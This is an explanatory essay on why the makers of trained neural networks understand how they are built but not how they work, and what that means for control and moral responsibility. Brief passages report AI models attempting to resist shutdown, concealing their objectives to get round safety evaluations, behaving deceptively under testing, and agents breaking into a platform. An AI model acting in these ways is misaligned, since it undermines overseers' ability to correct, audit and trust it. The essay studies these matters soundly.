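# Understanding, control and responsibility in opaque AI systems

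## What the makers of a trained AI system know, and what they do not

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from instructions that a person wrote. Most current AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are very large formulas full of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights determine the network's output for each input, and a procedure called training sets them. The people who run the training can state exactly how it works, but they often cannot explain why the finished system does a particular thing or predict what it will do next. Does knowing how someone made a system amount to understanding what it does? Where that understanding is missing, who controls the system, and who is responsible for the harm it causes?

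### Setting a weight by training

To make a program that converts yards to feet, a programmer ordinarily writes a rule that multiplies the yards by 3. If the program gives a wrong answer, the programmer can open the file and find the faulty line. Amodei (2025) makes the same point in *The Urgency of Interpretability* with a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to.

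Alternatively, the programmer can leave the number blank and write the model y = w·x, where x is the number of yards, y is the answer and w is a weight that starts at an arbitrary value, say 1. The programmer also supplies one example, in which the right answer for input 2 is 6, and a rule for changing w. The rule uses the slope of the squared error, (w·x − 6)². This slope is how fast the error rises or falls as w increases, and it equals 2·x·(w·x − 6). The rule moves w against the slope by a fixed fraction of it, called the learning rate, which is set here at 0.1. When w is 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low, and the slope is −16, so w goes up by 1.6.

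| Step | Weight before | Output (target 6) | Squared error | Slope | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 | −3.2 | 2.92 |
| 3 | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.0256 | −0.64 | 2.984 |

Each step closes four fifths of the remaining distance to 3. The programmer wrote the rule of change, the starting value, the example and the learning rate, and never wrote the 3. (Those choices do matter. With any learning rate above 0.25 the same procedure overshoots by more each time, and w never settles.)

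Anyone can understand this model, though. They can divide 6 by 2 to see that w must end up at 3, or open the finished program, read the number and predict its output for 500 yards.

A language model is trained by adjusting billions of weights. The training program works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, then moves them all a little at once. It repeats this across an enormous stock of text, where each example comes with a right answer, which for most of the training is just the next word. No one knows in advance which setting of the weights will predict text well. Nor does anyone have a description of the method for handling text that such a setting would amount to, since with that description they could have written the program by hand.

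There is also usually more than one set of weights that fits the training data. Suppose the small model has two inputs and two weights, y = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, and is trained only on a case where both inputs are 2 and the answer is 6. Any two weights that add up to 3 fit this example exactly. If the weights start at 1 and 0, training takes them to 2 and 1; if they start at 0 and 1, it takes them to 1 and 2. Given inputs of 2 and 0, which were not in the training data, the first model outputs 4 and the second outputs 2, only because their arbitrary starting weights differed.

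As a network grows, a single weight also stops meaning anything on its own. In the converter, the weight 3 was the rule. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron, the basic unit of the formula, connects to thousands of others in an ordinary large network, and most neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs. The company's researchers write, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Amodei, quoting his co-founder Chris Olah, says such systems are "grown more than they are built". He compares the developer to a gardener who chooses the species, the light and the trellis but cannot predict where the branches will go.

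### Construction, mechanism, behaviour and control

"Understanding" an AI system can mean several things, and people who argue about it often switch between meanings. Knowledge of construction means knowing the system's architecture (the layout of the formula), its training data, its objective (what counts as error) and its training procedure. Knowledge of mechanism means knowing which internal steps the finished system uses to turn an input into an output. Knowledge of behaviour means being able to predict what the system will do, including in situations no one has tried. Control is the ability to steer or stop a system, rather than a kind of knowledge.

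The yards-to-feet converter is a poor guide to all this, because whoever has one of the four there has the rest for free. Ordinary life pulls them apart:

- Someone sows a wildflower meadow and then moves house. They know the seed mix, the soil and the date of sowing, which is construction. They cannot describe what goes on inside a germinating seed or say which flower will stand where in the third summer, and they are no longer around to weed.
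- A television viewer watches a glass lottery drum. The air jets, the collisions and the tube that catches a ball are all in plain sight, so the viewer knows the mechanism. The viewer has no idea who made the drum or how, cannot name the next number, and cannot influence it.
- A neighbour knows that the dog next door will bark at the postman, and at a new postman too. That is knowledge of behaviour, from someone who did not raise the dog, could not explain its brain and cannot make it stop.
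- A train passenger can pull the emergency handle. This gives control to a person who may know nothing about how engineers built the train, how its brakes work or where it is due to halt next.

Even in the last case, the passenger has to know one thing about the train's behaviour, that it stops when someone pulls the handle. Control always requires at least that much prediction, and with AI systems even that much can be uncertain. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus for its stock market listing that AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour such as attempts to resist shutdown.

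Amodei thinks it matters a great deal that developers cannot see a system's internal mechanisms. He argues that this leaves them unable to meaningfully predict harmful behaviour that no one intended, and so they struggle to rule it out. People can predict many things whose insides they have never seen, such as a neighbour's dog, but the dog behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. Amodei is worried about deceit, where a system's behaviour during a test is itself in doubt, and he compares testing for it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Where concealment is unlikely, a long record of behaviour may well be enough to predict what a system will do.

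Developers have been fairly open about the gaps in their knowledge, which concern how their systems work and behave, never how to build them. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". In September 2026, some weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quoted Anthropic's Evan Hubinger as saying that auditing models for alignment (roughly, whether they keep to the goals their developers intended) "is starting to get really hard". Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it was less confident in its assessment of one unreleased model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

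The prospectus goes further, warning that the company's ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline" because the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly for legal protection, so the risk report is probably better evidence of what the staff believe.

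Interpretability research tries to explain a trained network by examining its internal workings. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that networks may be much easier to understand than the field had assumed. One of his examples is a neuron in an early image-recognition model that responded to both cars and cats. The neuron seemed to have no coherent function, but Cammarata thinks it was detecting a V shape that the two have in common. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since networks could be easier to understand than expected even if researchers have so far understood very little of them.

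### Opaque to whom?

These systems are usually called opaque. A system is opaque to a given person when that person cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats opacity as a property of the relation between a person and a system, so the same system can be opaque to one person and not to another. If a bank's software rejects a credit card application, for example, the applicant cannot find out why, but an analyst at the bank perhaps can.

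*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, credit scoring and search engines. A company or state may keep the workings secret on purpose, people may lack the technical skill to read them, or the opacity may come from the characteristics of learned models and the scale at which they operate. Each source needs a different remedy. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and education or a hired expert addresses lack of skill, but neither does much about the third source. For example, several companies publish the weights of their language models, but even a first-rate engineer who downloads them gets a file of many billions of numbers with no explanation of what they do.

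Müller classifies opacity by who lacks knowledge of the system. Under shallow opacity, the person affected does not know what the system does, although the institution could find out if it wanted to. Under standard opacity, the analysts do not know either. Under deep opacity, they could not know even with their best efforts.

That last idea goes back to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulation in science, not AI. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know at t some epistemically relevant element of the process. The process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's own nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements. What counts as relevant varies. For example, a step in a mathematical proof may be necessary to convince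 one reader but too trivial to mention to another. The weaker definition is very easy to meet, and it applies to most drivers and their cars. The stronger one matters more philosophically, and Humphreys thought that most simulations satisfy it because their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

He dated the change to the mid-1940s, when scientists first ran such calculations on electronic computers. This seems to conflict with Amodei's statement that the present lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". However, scientists who write a simulation generally choose its equations and know what each variable stands for, even though they cannot follow the run. The developers of a trained network cannot follow its run either, and nobody chose its contents.

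Even if someone could follow the whole run, that would not be enough to understand the network. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, but nothing on the tape would be labelled turbulence or temperature. Similarly, a computer can log every multiplication a network performs, but the log is useless to a person who lacks the concepts to interpret it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, reports Florian Boge's distinction between having no insight into how a model operates and having no insight into what it represents. This gap exists even in the one-weight model. A reader can see that it multiplies by 3, but cannot tell from the 3 alone whether it converts yards to feet or adds up the bill for three-dollar coffees.

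Greif reads "essentially" opaque to mean opaque to the extent that the people concerned have no realistic means of getting past their limits, which need not be permanent. On that reading, better tools could make a process less opaque to the same people, and whether they will is a question for experiment.

### The two conditions of responsibility

Opacity is more than a scientific problem because people have to answer for what these systems do. Philosophers commonly hold that a person is morally responsible for an action, meaning open to praise or blame for it, only if they meet two conditions. The control condition is that they had suitable control over what happened. The epistemic condition is that they knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, traces both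 to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, where an action must originate in the agent and the agent must not be ignorant of what they are doing.

Automation makes human control harder most obviously when machines act before a person can step in. Coeckelbergh's examples include high-frequency trading and missile defence. He assumes that machines cannot be responsible, which leaves open the question of which human is. Andreas Matthias called this problem the responsibility gap, and the term is still used.

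The epistemic condition for moral responsibility concerns what a person knew, and whether they could have found out more and ought to have tried. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a button on a gym wall. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him. But if he works at the gym, threw away the instruction booklet unread and walked past a sign saying what the button did, his ignorance is his own fault, and most philosophers think it does not fully excuse him. People can be ignorant about AI systems for very different reasons. An applicant may not know how a bank's system works because the bank keeps it secret, while an engineer may not understand a system because it has a billion weights.

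Philosophers also disagree about how specific the foresight has to be. Some hold that John must have believed that Mary in particular might break an arm. Others think it enough that he believed someone might get hurt, and many ask only whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. A developer who cannot list in advance what a model will do will usually fail the strict test for any particular accident. The looser tests are much easier to meet, especially for a company that has already warned its investors, as Nolan reports Anthropic did, that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale".

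## Philosophical arguments: does building a machine mean understanding it?

The belief that people understand what they make is much older than computing. It underlies a common reply to worries about AI, that someone must know how the system works because someone built it. Philosophers and engineers have defended the belief in several forms, and others have attacked it since the early years of electronic computers.

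### The maker's claim to knowledge

The best-known version comes from Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples, who wrote in 1710 that "the true is precisely what is made". He was arguing against Descartes, who looked for truth in clear and distinct ideas. Vico thought that to know a thing is to know how it came to be, or the "genus or mode by which a thing is made" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico*). People can be sure that they think, but they do not know how thinking comes about because they did not make their own minds. Esposito's *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition* gives the example of a sceptic with a toothache, who cannot doubt the pain but can doubt any account of its cause.

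On this principle, only the maker of a thing can know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico* explains that, on this view, only God can know nature, because God made it, while people can know the laws, languages and customs they made themselves. People should then be able to know a computer program especially well, since they are responsible for all of it.

In Vico's own account of lawmaking, legislators choose whatever seems useful at the time and, without knowing it, carry out the plan of divine providence. The person who understands the law is the philosopher who later traces how it arose. So Vico seems to claim that people can work out how a human product came about, not that its makers knew what they were making. The historian Perez Zagorin, whose objection Esposito discusses, doubts even this weaker claim. He sees no reason why history should be easier to know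 than nature just because people made it, and he thinks the ambiguity of language probably makes it harder. English speakers made English, but most of them could more easily explain why ice melts than why the past tense of "go" is "went".

Esposito traces the idea from ancient Greece through Francis Bacon to the physicist Richard Feynman. When scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterial cell with a synthetic genome, they encoded in its DNA a line from Feynman's blackboard: "What I cannot build, I cannot understand". According to this line, anyone who understands a thing must be able to build it. It doesn't follow that everyone who builds a thing understands it. Bakers made good bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Vico did claim that the implication holds in both directions, since he held that the true and the made are interchangeable. But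 Feynman's line doesn't support the inference that AI developers understand their systems because they built them.

Ada Lovelace applied a version of the maker's claim to computing in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform" (quoted in MacTutor's *Ada Lovelace*). The claim was close to true for that machine, because an operator would have had to set out the operations in advance. But Lovelace did not think that the people giving the orders would already know everything that would result. In the longer extract in Libarynth's *the analytical engine*, she expects that rearranging mathematical formulas to suit the engine will give new insight into the mathematics itself.

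### Turing's ignorant teacher

More than a century later, Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, treated Lovelace's remark as one of the main objections to the idea that machines could think. Early in the paper, he says he would like to allow for a machine that works even though its engineers cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates, because their method was "largely experimental". He then restricts the discussion to digital computers for an unrelated reason, which is to exclude a human being whom biologists had grown from a single cell. The restriction seems to imply that the makers do know how their machine operates, since a digital computer follows a table of instructions, and Turing agrees that anyone who has the table can, in principle, predict what the machine will do.

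Machines frequently surprised Turing, usually, he admitted, because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect, or had done it carelessly. He thought that people who deny that machines can surprise anyone wrongly assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it has the fact, a mistake he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians. In a sudoku, for example, the printed numbers and the rules determine every empty square, but a person who knows all of them may still need half an hour to work out what goes in the middle.

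Turing had also put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. This challenge applies only to people who see just the replies. Turing had the program and could have worked out any reply by hand, given enough time, so the example is weaker evidence against the maker's claim than it seems.

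Turing's learning machine is a much harder case for the idea that building a machine means understanding it. He thought a program for his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, would need at most about a billion digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people would need fifty years to write it. He suggested writing a far simpler program instead, modelled on a child's mind, and then teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments. The teacher, he wrote, will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil to some extent. The teacher avoids the labour of writing the full program but gives up knowledge of the mechanism, and knows the machine's behaviour only about as well as a regular observer would.

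Turing expected some readers to find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical, because a machine's rules should determine how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules governing the learning stay fixed, while the learning changes other rules that hold only for a time. He suggested a parallel with the US Constitution. In a neural network, the procedure for adjusting the weights stays the same and the weights change. Lovelace's remark fits the procedure well enough, since developers know how to order a computer to carry it out. They do not know how to order a computer to recognise a cat, yet it can do so after training.

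All this was a forecast. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

By the end of the 1950s, Arthur Samuel at IBM had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts), and the mathematician Norbert Wiener made IBM's checkers machines the main example in a lecture about automation. Wiener (1960) explains in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that the simplest game-playing programs score each possible move using fixed numbers for such things as pieces gained and freedom of movement. A learning program pauses from time to time to review its past games and work out which set of numbers would have fitted the wins best. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the machine could beat its programmer.

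Wiener concluded that such machines escape from the completely effective control of the people who make them. This is a bit strong for the checkers program, which could only move pieces and which its programmer could switch off at any time. But the programmer could no longer predict its next move or tell whether that move was good. Wiener's broader argument was against the popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People took this to mean that a machine must always remain open to human interference, and he thought that belief made them careless.

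His main argument is that understanding may come too late. He grants that people may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build, but this may happen only after the machine has finished its task, or after a generation. Similarly, a driver can see a wall and understand the danger, but brake a second too late to avoid hitting it.

Wiener compares the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient gets no signals from the muscles and tendons about the body's position or whether it is about to fall, and so cannot stand up. Similarly, an operator may have a working switch but not know until too late when to turn the machine off. A train passenger with a hand on the emergency handle has the same problem if nobody has told them that the bridge ahead is down. The power to stop a system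 does little good unless the operator knows enough about its behaviour to tell when to use it.

One of Wiener's own examples suggests that this often does not also require knowledge of mechanism. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt, having learned only after six months of surplus bottles that production should have stopped. The factory is not opaque, and the owner could know exactly how it makes bottles and still be ruined. A weekly count of the bottles in the warehouse would have prevented the bankruptcy. Knowledge of mechanism becomes important when such checks would find nothing wrong, because the machine's behaviour looks fine until the damage happens.

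Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960. In the extract on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer".

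But a result can follow from the programmer's rules without the programmer knowing it, just as the solution to a sudoku follows from the printed numbers whether or not anyone has solved it. "Put in" can mean that everything in the output was caused by something people supplied, which is true of any working computer, or that people knew what they were supplying. Only the second meaning would let anyone conclude that people understand a program because they wrote it, and Samuel's own program is a counterexample to the claim in that sense.

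The abstract of Samuel's paper on his checkers program lists what he gave it: the rules of the game, "a sense of direction", and an incomplete and partly redundant list of features that people thought had something to do with winning. He did not specify how much each feature mattered, or whether it helped or hurt a player, because nobody knew. After eight or ten hours of play, the program had found settings that let it play better than Samuel. He had written the procedure that found those settings, but he could not have supplied them himself.

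He could read them afterwards, though. Each number belonged to a feature that a person had chosen and named, so anyone who knew checkers could see from the list which features had come to matter most in the program's play. This made the teacher's ignorance, which Turing had predicted, fairly easy to remedy, but a language model's weights have no such names.

Samuel's argument was stronger on will and blame. He denies in his reply that machines have purposes of their own, and a program can reach a result that nobody foresaw without having any. He also knew that engineers could try to build without understanding first. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) describes two approaches to the subject, one aimed at "a complete understanding of the intellectual processes involved" and the other at duplication. He never accepted Wiener's view. In comments on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel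 (1981) still complained of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and of people who were "flaying the computer for man's failings". The second complaint is about who deserves the blame, and it could be right even if the programmer had no idea what the program would do.

### A short recipe and a long result

People's ability to read the result of training probably depends a good deal on its length. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) base their whole argument on length. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in under 100 lines of code, and ordinary university courses teach what those lines do. Training then produces millions of weights. Anyone with the file can inspect all the weights and every operation the network performs. Yet Lillicrap and Kording write that neither they nor anyone they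 know feels able to explain how such a network distinguishes a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

Lillicrap and Kording explain this by compressibility, meaning whether a much shorter description could do the same job as a long one. Tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules is unbeatable. A person can learn those rules in a minute and then understands how to play, in a perfectly good sense of the word. No one knows a compact way even to evaluate a position in Go, and people have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules of good Go as heavy-tailed, meaning that after a player has learned any small number of them, the rest still hold a lot of information about how to play better. A network that plays at the highest level has to contain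 the information that short books leave out.

They put the difference down partly to the number of possible games. Even the reasonably likely games of Go, with 800 moves and 100 options for each move, number 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰. A fact that rules out half of them hardly helps. But a huge number of possible games does not by itself prevent a short rule. Suppose two players take turns laying identical coins on a round table, without overlaps, and whoever has no room left loses. There are enormously many possible games, yet the first player can always win by laying a coin in the exact centre and then mirroring every move the opponent makes. So the main reason to think Go has no short rule set is that people have looked for one for a very long time without finding one, which is good evidence but not a proof.

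Their other argument, which seems stronger, is that very little of the information in a network comes from the code. Most comes from the training data, and so from the world, which is full of facts that can't be deduced from anything simpler. Balloons are their example. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. A summary that contained all such knowledge could not be short. Experiments on shrinking trained networks are consistent with this. Lillicrap and Kording report that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, do not readily compress below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and a person cannot make sense of the compressed versions either.

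Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people understand the recipe for a network (its architecture, objective and learning rule) far better than they understand the result. They also think the recipe is more useful to know. An engineer who has it can alter it to build something for a different problem, whereas a finished network is of little use beyond its original task to someone who doesn't know how it learned. They recommend that neuroscientists, too, spend less effort asking how the brain works and more asking how it learns to work. Vico held a similar view, that to know a thing is to know how it came about. But Lillicrap and Kording deny that knowing how a network came about means understanding how it works.

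A short description does not guarantee understanding. Turing's program at Manchester was tiny, but a person who had read every line would still have needed to work through the calculation to learn what it would reply. Turing had also proved in the 1930s that for some questions about programs there is no general method of finding the answer. The Manchester example does not contradict Lillicrap and Kording, who say only that, so far, compactness is necessary for what they would call a meaningful understanding.

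They leave open that somebody may one day find a language for describing trained networks compactly. Their test for such a language is whether programmers could use it to write a powerful image-recognition network directly, without training. This is Feynman's standard again, and it brings out two meanings of "build". Developers know how to produce a network that recognises cats, but they cannot choose each part for what it will do, as a watchmaker does.

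### Whether a theory could close the gap

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) use the argument from length against researchers who try to explain networks by examining their parts. They argue that a huge model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If so, these researchers are looking for something that does not exist.

This is a strong argument against hoping for a complete explanation, but a much weaker one against partial explanations. When a train is late, "a signal failed at the junction" is enough to answer a passenger's question, though it leaves out nearly everything about the railway. There may or may not be an equally short answer to why a model refuses one kind of request, and we can't tell which from the size of the model. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, reports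 that the field's success stories are increasing rapidly, although he says that he and his colleagues are used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

In April 2026, fourteen researchers who work on the mathematics of neural networks published a more ambitious reply, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026). They argue that the central obstacle is complexity, not opacity, because nothing about the learning process is hidden. The developers chose the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule, and they can record every weight at every step, which is more than scientists can do with most complex systems. Theory is hard because all these ingredients interact in a very large number of dimensions. The researchers evidently use "opacity" to mean concealment, which Burrell's third source of opacity doesn't require, so this part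 of the disagreement is mostly about what the word means.

Simon and colleagues want a "mechanics" of learning, modelled on the branches of physics that describe a fluid or a gas without following each particle. It would predict coarse statistics of a network's training, finished weights and performance. They argue that such a theory is on the way, partly because mathematicians can already solve some simplified cases exactly.

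The one-weight program that converts yards to feet is a case simple enough to solve on paper. Its weight starts at 1 and should reach 3, so it starts 2 away. Each training step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − 8η, where η is the learning rate and the 8 comes from the single training example (it is 2x², with x = 2). With a learning rate of 0.1 the multiplier is 0.2, and after n steps the weight is

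w = 3 − 2 · (0.2)ⁿ

Anyone can use this formula to find the weight after fifty steps without running them. Learning rates above 0.25 fail because the multiplier, 1 − 8η, is then less than −1 and the distance grows. In this case, someone who knows how the system is built can also know the result. It remains open how far this holds as systems grow from one weight to billions.

Theory already goes quite far in places. Developers have to choose a learning rate for each large network, and under the usual set-up the best rate falls as the network gets wider, meaning it has more neurons in each layer. A rate that works on a small network is therefore wrong for a large one. Theorists studied what happens as the width grows towards infinity, and derived a way of scaling the learning rate and other settings with width so that their best values stay almost constant. Developers can now tune a small network,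 which is cheaper, and carry the settings over to a large one. Simon and colleagues admit that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well at the widths used in practice. They count scaling laws, which relate a model's average error to its size and training, as another early success.

Lillicrap and Kording distrusted the comparison with physics. A few numbers such as temperature and pressure can describe a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and have short memories. Each cell in a brain may be unique, and its memory effectively goes back to the animal's birth. They wrote this about brains, but a trained network also carries traces of everything in its training. Simon and colleagues can still point to regularities across networks. Image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Larger and better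 networks also tend to represent their inputs in increasingly similar ways, though the degree of similarity depends on the measure used. If networks with different designs learn much the same things, what they learn probably reflects something simpler than any one set of weights.

The two groups agree more than their tone suggests. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that any compact description could do the network's job, and Simon and colleagues do not offer one. Simon and colleagues invite the reader to try writing a function that distinguishes dogs from cats using pixel values, and remark that people invented deep learning because this is so difficult. They also call the present understanding of networks "primitive" and say that developers still find their training methods largely by trial and error.

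They also call the mechanics of learning the physics of neural networks, interpretability the biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals the psychology. They acknowledge that their own theory is farthest from the psychology. A bank that wants to know whether its chatbot will lie to a customer is asking a psychological question, which it can't answer by correctly predicting the chatbot's average error at guessing the next word.

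### Understanding without the inner detail

People may not need to know what goes on inside a model to gain understanding from it. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that when scientists use a model to study something such as a disease, link uncertainty limits their understanding more than the model's complexity does. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing being studied. A network that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and cancerous can help doctors understand skin cancer because a lot of independent research ties the look of a mole to the disease. A network that sorts photographs of faces by sexual orientation gives much less understanding because no comparable research ties the look of a face to sexual orientation.

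This argument is persuasive about science, but it concerns understanding the disease, not the network. Doctors could learn a good deal about skin cancer from the network and still not know why it called a particular mole harmless. The link may also depend on the network's inner details. If doctors had photographed cancerous moles with a ruler beside them more often than harmless ones, a network could score well by detecting rulers, and the established research on moles would have no bearing on what it was doing. Someone would have to look inside the network or test it on photographs without rulers to discover this.

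Andrés Páez asks about understanding the model itself, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A person has functional understanding of a device if they know what it is for and what it does in response to various inputs, without knowing how. Most people understand a microwave oven in this way, and it is enough for heating soup. Páez thinks that a purely functional approach is not enough for machine learning models. In his view the best way to understand one is through a simpler model that approximates it, for example a decision tree, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer. The chart will not be strictly true of the network. Páez accepts this, because many networks are so complex that a demand for strict truth would rule out understanding them altogether. (Physics teachers make a similar bargain when they draw a slope without friction.)

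The microwave illustrates why he wants more than function. People rely, without thinking about it, on a microwave treating a new soup much like any other. They can't assume that a network will treat a new input like familiar ones. The simpler model has a similar weakness, since people can check it against the network only on inputs they have tried. Lillicrap and Kording also note that even the small networks that read handwritten digits do not readily compress into a form that people can follow. A readable stand-in for a whole language model therefore looks unlikely, though one for a single narrow task, such as approving loans, may well be possible.

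### Where the two sides still disagree

Much of this argument comes from different uses of "understand". Vico means knowing how a thing came to be, and Samuel's reply to Wiener likewise requires only knowing that the output comes from rules a person wrote. Turing and Wiener mean knowing what happens inside the machine while it works, and Wiener adds that a person must know this in time. Lillicrap and Kording, like Hendrycks and Hiscott, want a description short enough for a person to hold in mind. Simon and colleagues would accept equations that get the averages right. Sullivan is mostly interested in understanding the world, and Páez in whatever lets a user make sense of the model.

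No one in this debate disputes that the makers of a trained network understand it in the sense of knowing how it was built. But that does not mean they understand the mechanism by which it works. Samuel's checkers program shows that a person can write every rule of a learning procedure without knowing what the procedure will find.

Researchers disagree about mechanism, specifically about whether large trained networks have descriptions that are far shorter than their weights and still explain what the networks do. Argument alone probably cannot settle this. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that such descriptions exist, and Lillicrap and Kording are pessimistic about finding them for any network whose task is as messy as the world. Simon and colleagues expect to find simpler regularities beneath the complexity, though the theory they describe would capture only the coarse ones. Being able to write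 a good image-recognition network by hand would go a long way towards settling the question.

How detailed knowledge of behaviour has to be depends on what it is for. A developer deciding how large a network to train can work with averages, but Wiener's operator, ready to switch the machine off, needs to know what that particular machine is about to do next.

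## Mathematical results on predicting a program from its code

The file of a trained network contains a complete description of the program. Mathematicians have proved several results about how far such a description helps in predicting the program's behaviour. Some are famous, and people easily read too much into them.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to work out whether a program will stop or run forever, given its text and input. Turing proved in 1936 that no single method gets this right for every program.

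If someone had such a method, they could write it as a program called Checker and use Checker in a second program called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and runs Checker to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If Checker's output is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop, and if the output is "runs for ever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Checker predicts. Checker is wrong about at least this program, and the same argument applies to any other method.

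Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost every question about what a program does. Suppose someone had a test that could tell, for every program, whether it doubles whatever number the user types. They could use it to find out whether any program P stops on a given input. They would write a new program that first runs P on that input, throws away the result, and only then doubles the user's number. The new program doubles numbers if P stops, and never gets that far if P doesn't. The test would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same trick works for any property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. (If programs that never output anything have the property, the argument uses the opposite property instead.)

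Both theorems rule out a method that works for every program. They don't show that any particular program is unpredictable. For example, anyone can see that the yards-to-feet converter will stop and what it will output. The theorems also apply to both handwritten and trained programs, so they can't be the reason language models are harder to predict than converters.

A network with fixed weights and a limited input always stops, because it performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions. A language model runs its network once for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, up to a maximum that the operator sets. So in principle, someone with the weights could run the model on every permitted input and make a table of the results. AI agents complicate this a little, because an agent that writes and runs its own code could run any program. A time limit removes this difficulty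 in principle, because anyone can find out whether a program stops within an hour by running it for an hour.

The limit on the input also matters. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They asked how long the examples must be to guarantee that a model that gets them all right will also get longer inputs right. They proved that no program can compute this length for transformers in general. For transformers that store numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do, a program can compute it, but the length grows exponentially, so the obstacle is the amount of computation needed. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) likewise proves that two such transformers agree on every input if they agree on all inputs up to a certain length.

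### What it costs to check a network

A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000 possibilities for each place, which makes

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 7.9 × 10⁴⁶⁹

possible prompts. The observable universe contains very roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each of them were a computer that had tested a million billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would by now have got to prompts of about 24 tokens.

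Most of these prompts are gibberish, and a developer who only wants to know how the system behaves on average can test a sample. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use produce no failures, the failure rate for such prompts is very probably below 1 in 1,000. That may be good enough for a chatbot that recommends films, but the test could miss a rare disaster, and it is weak evidence about prompts from someone trying to cause one.

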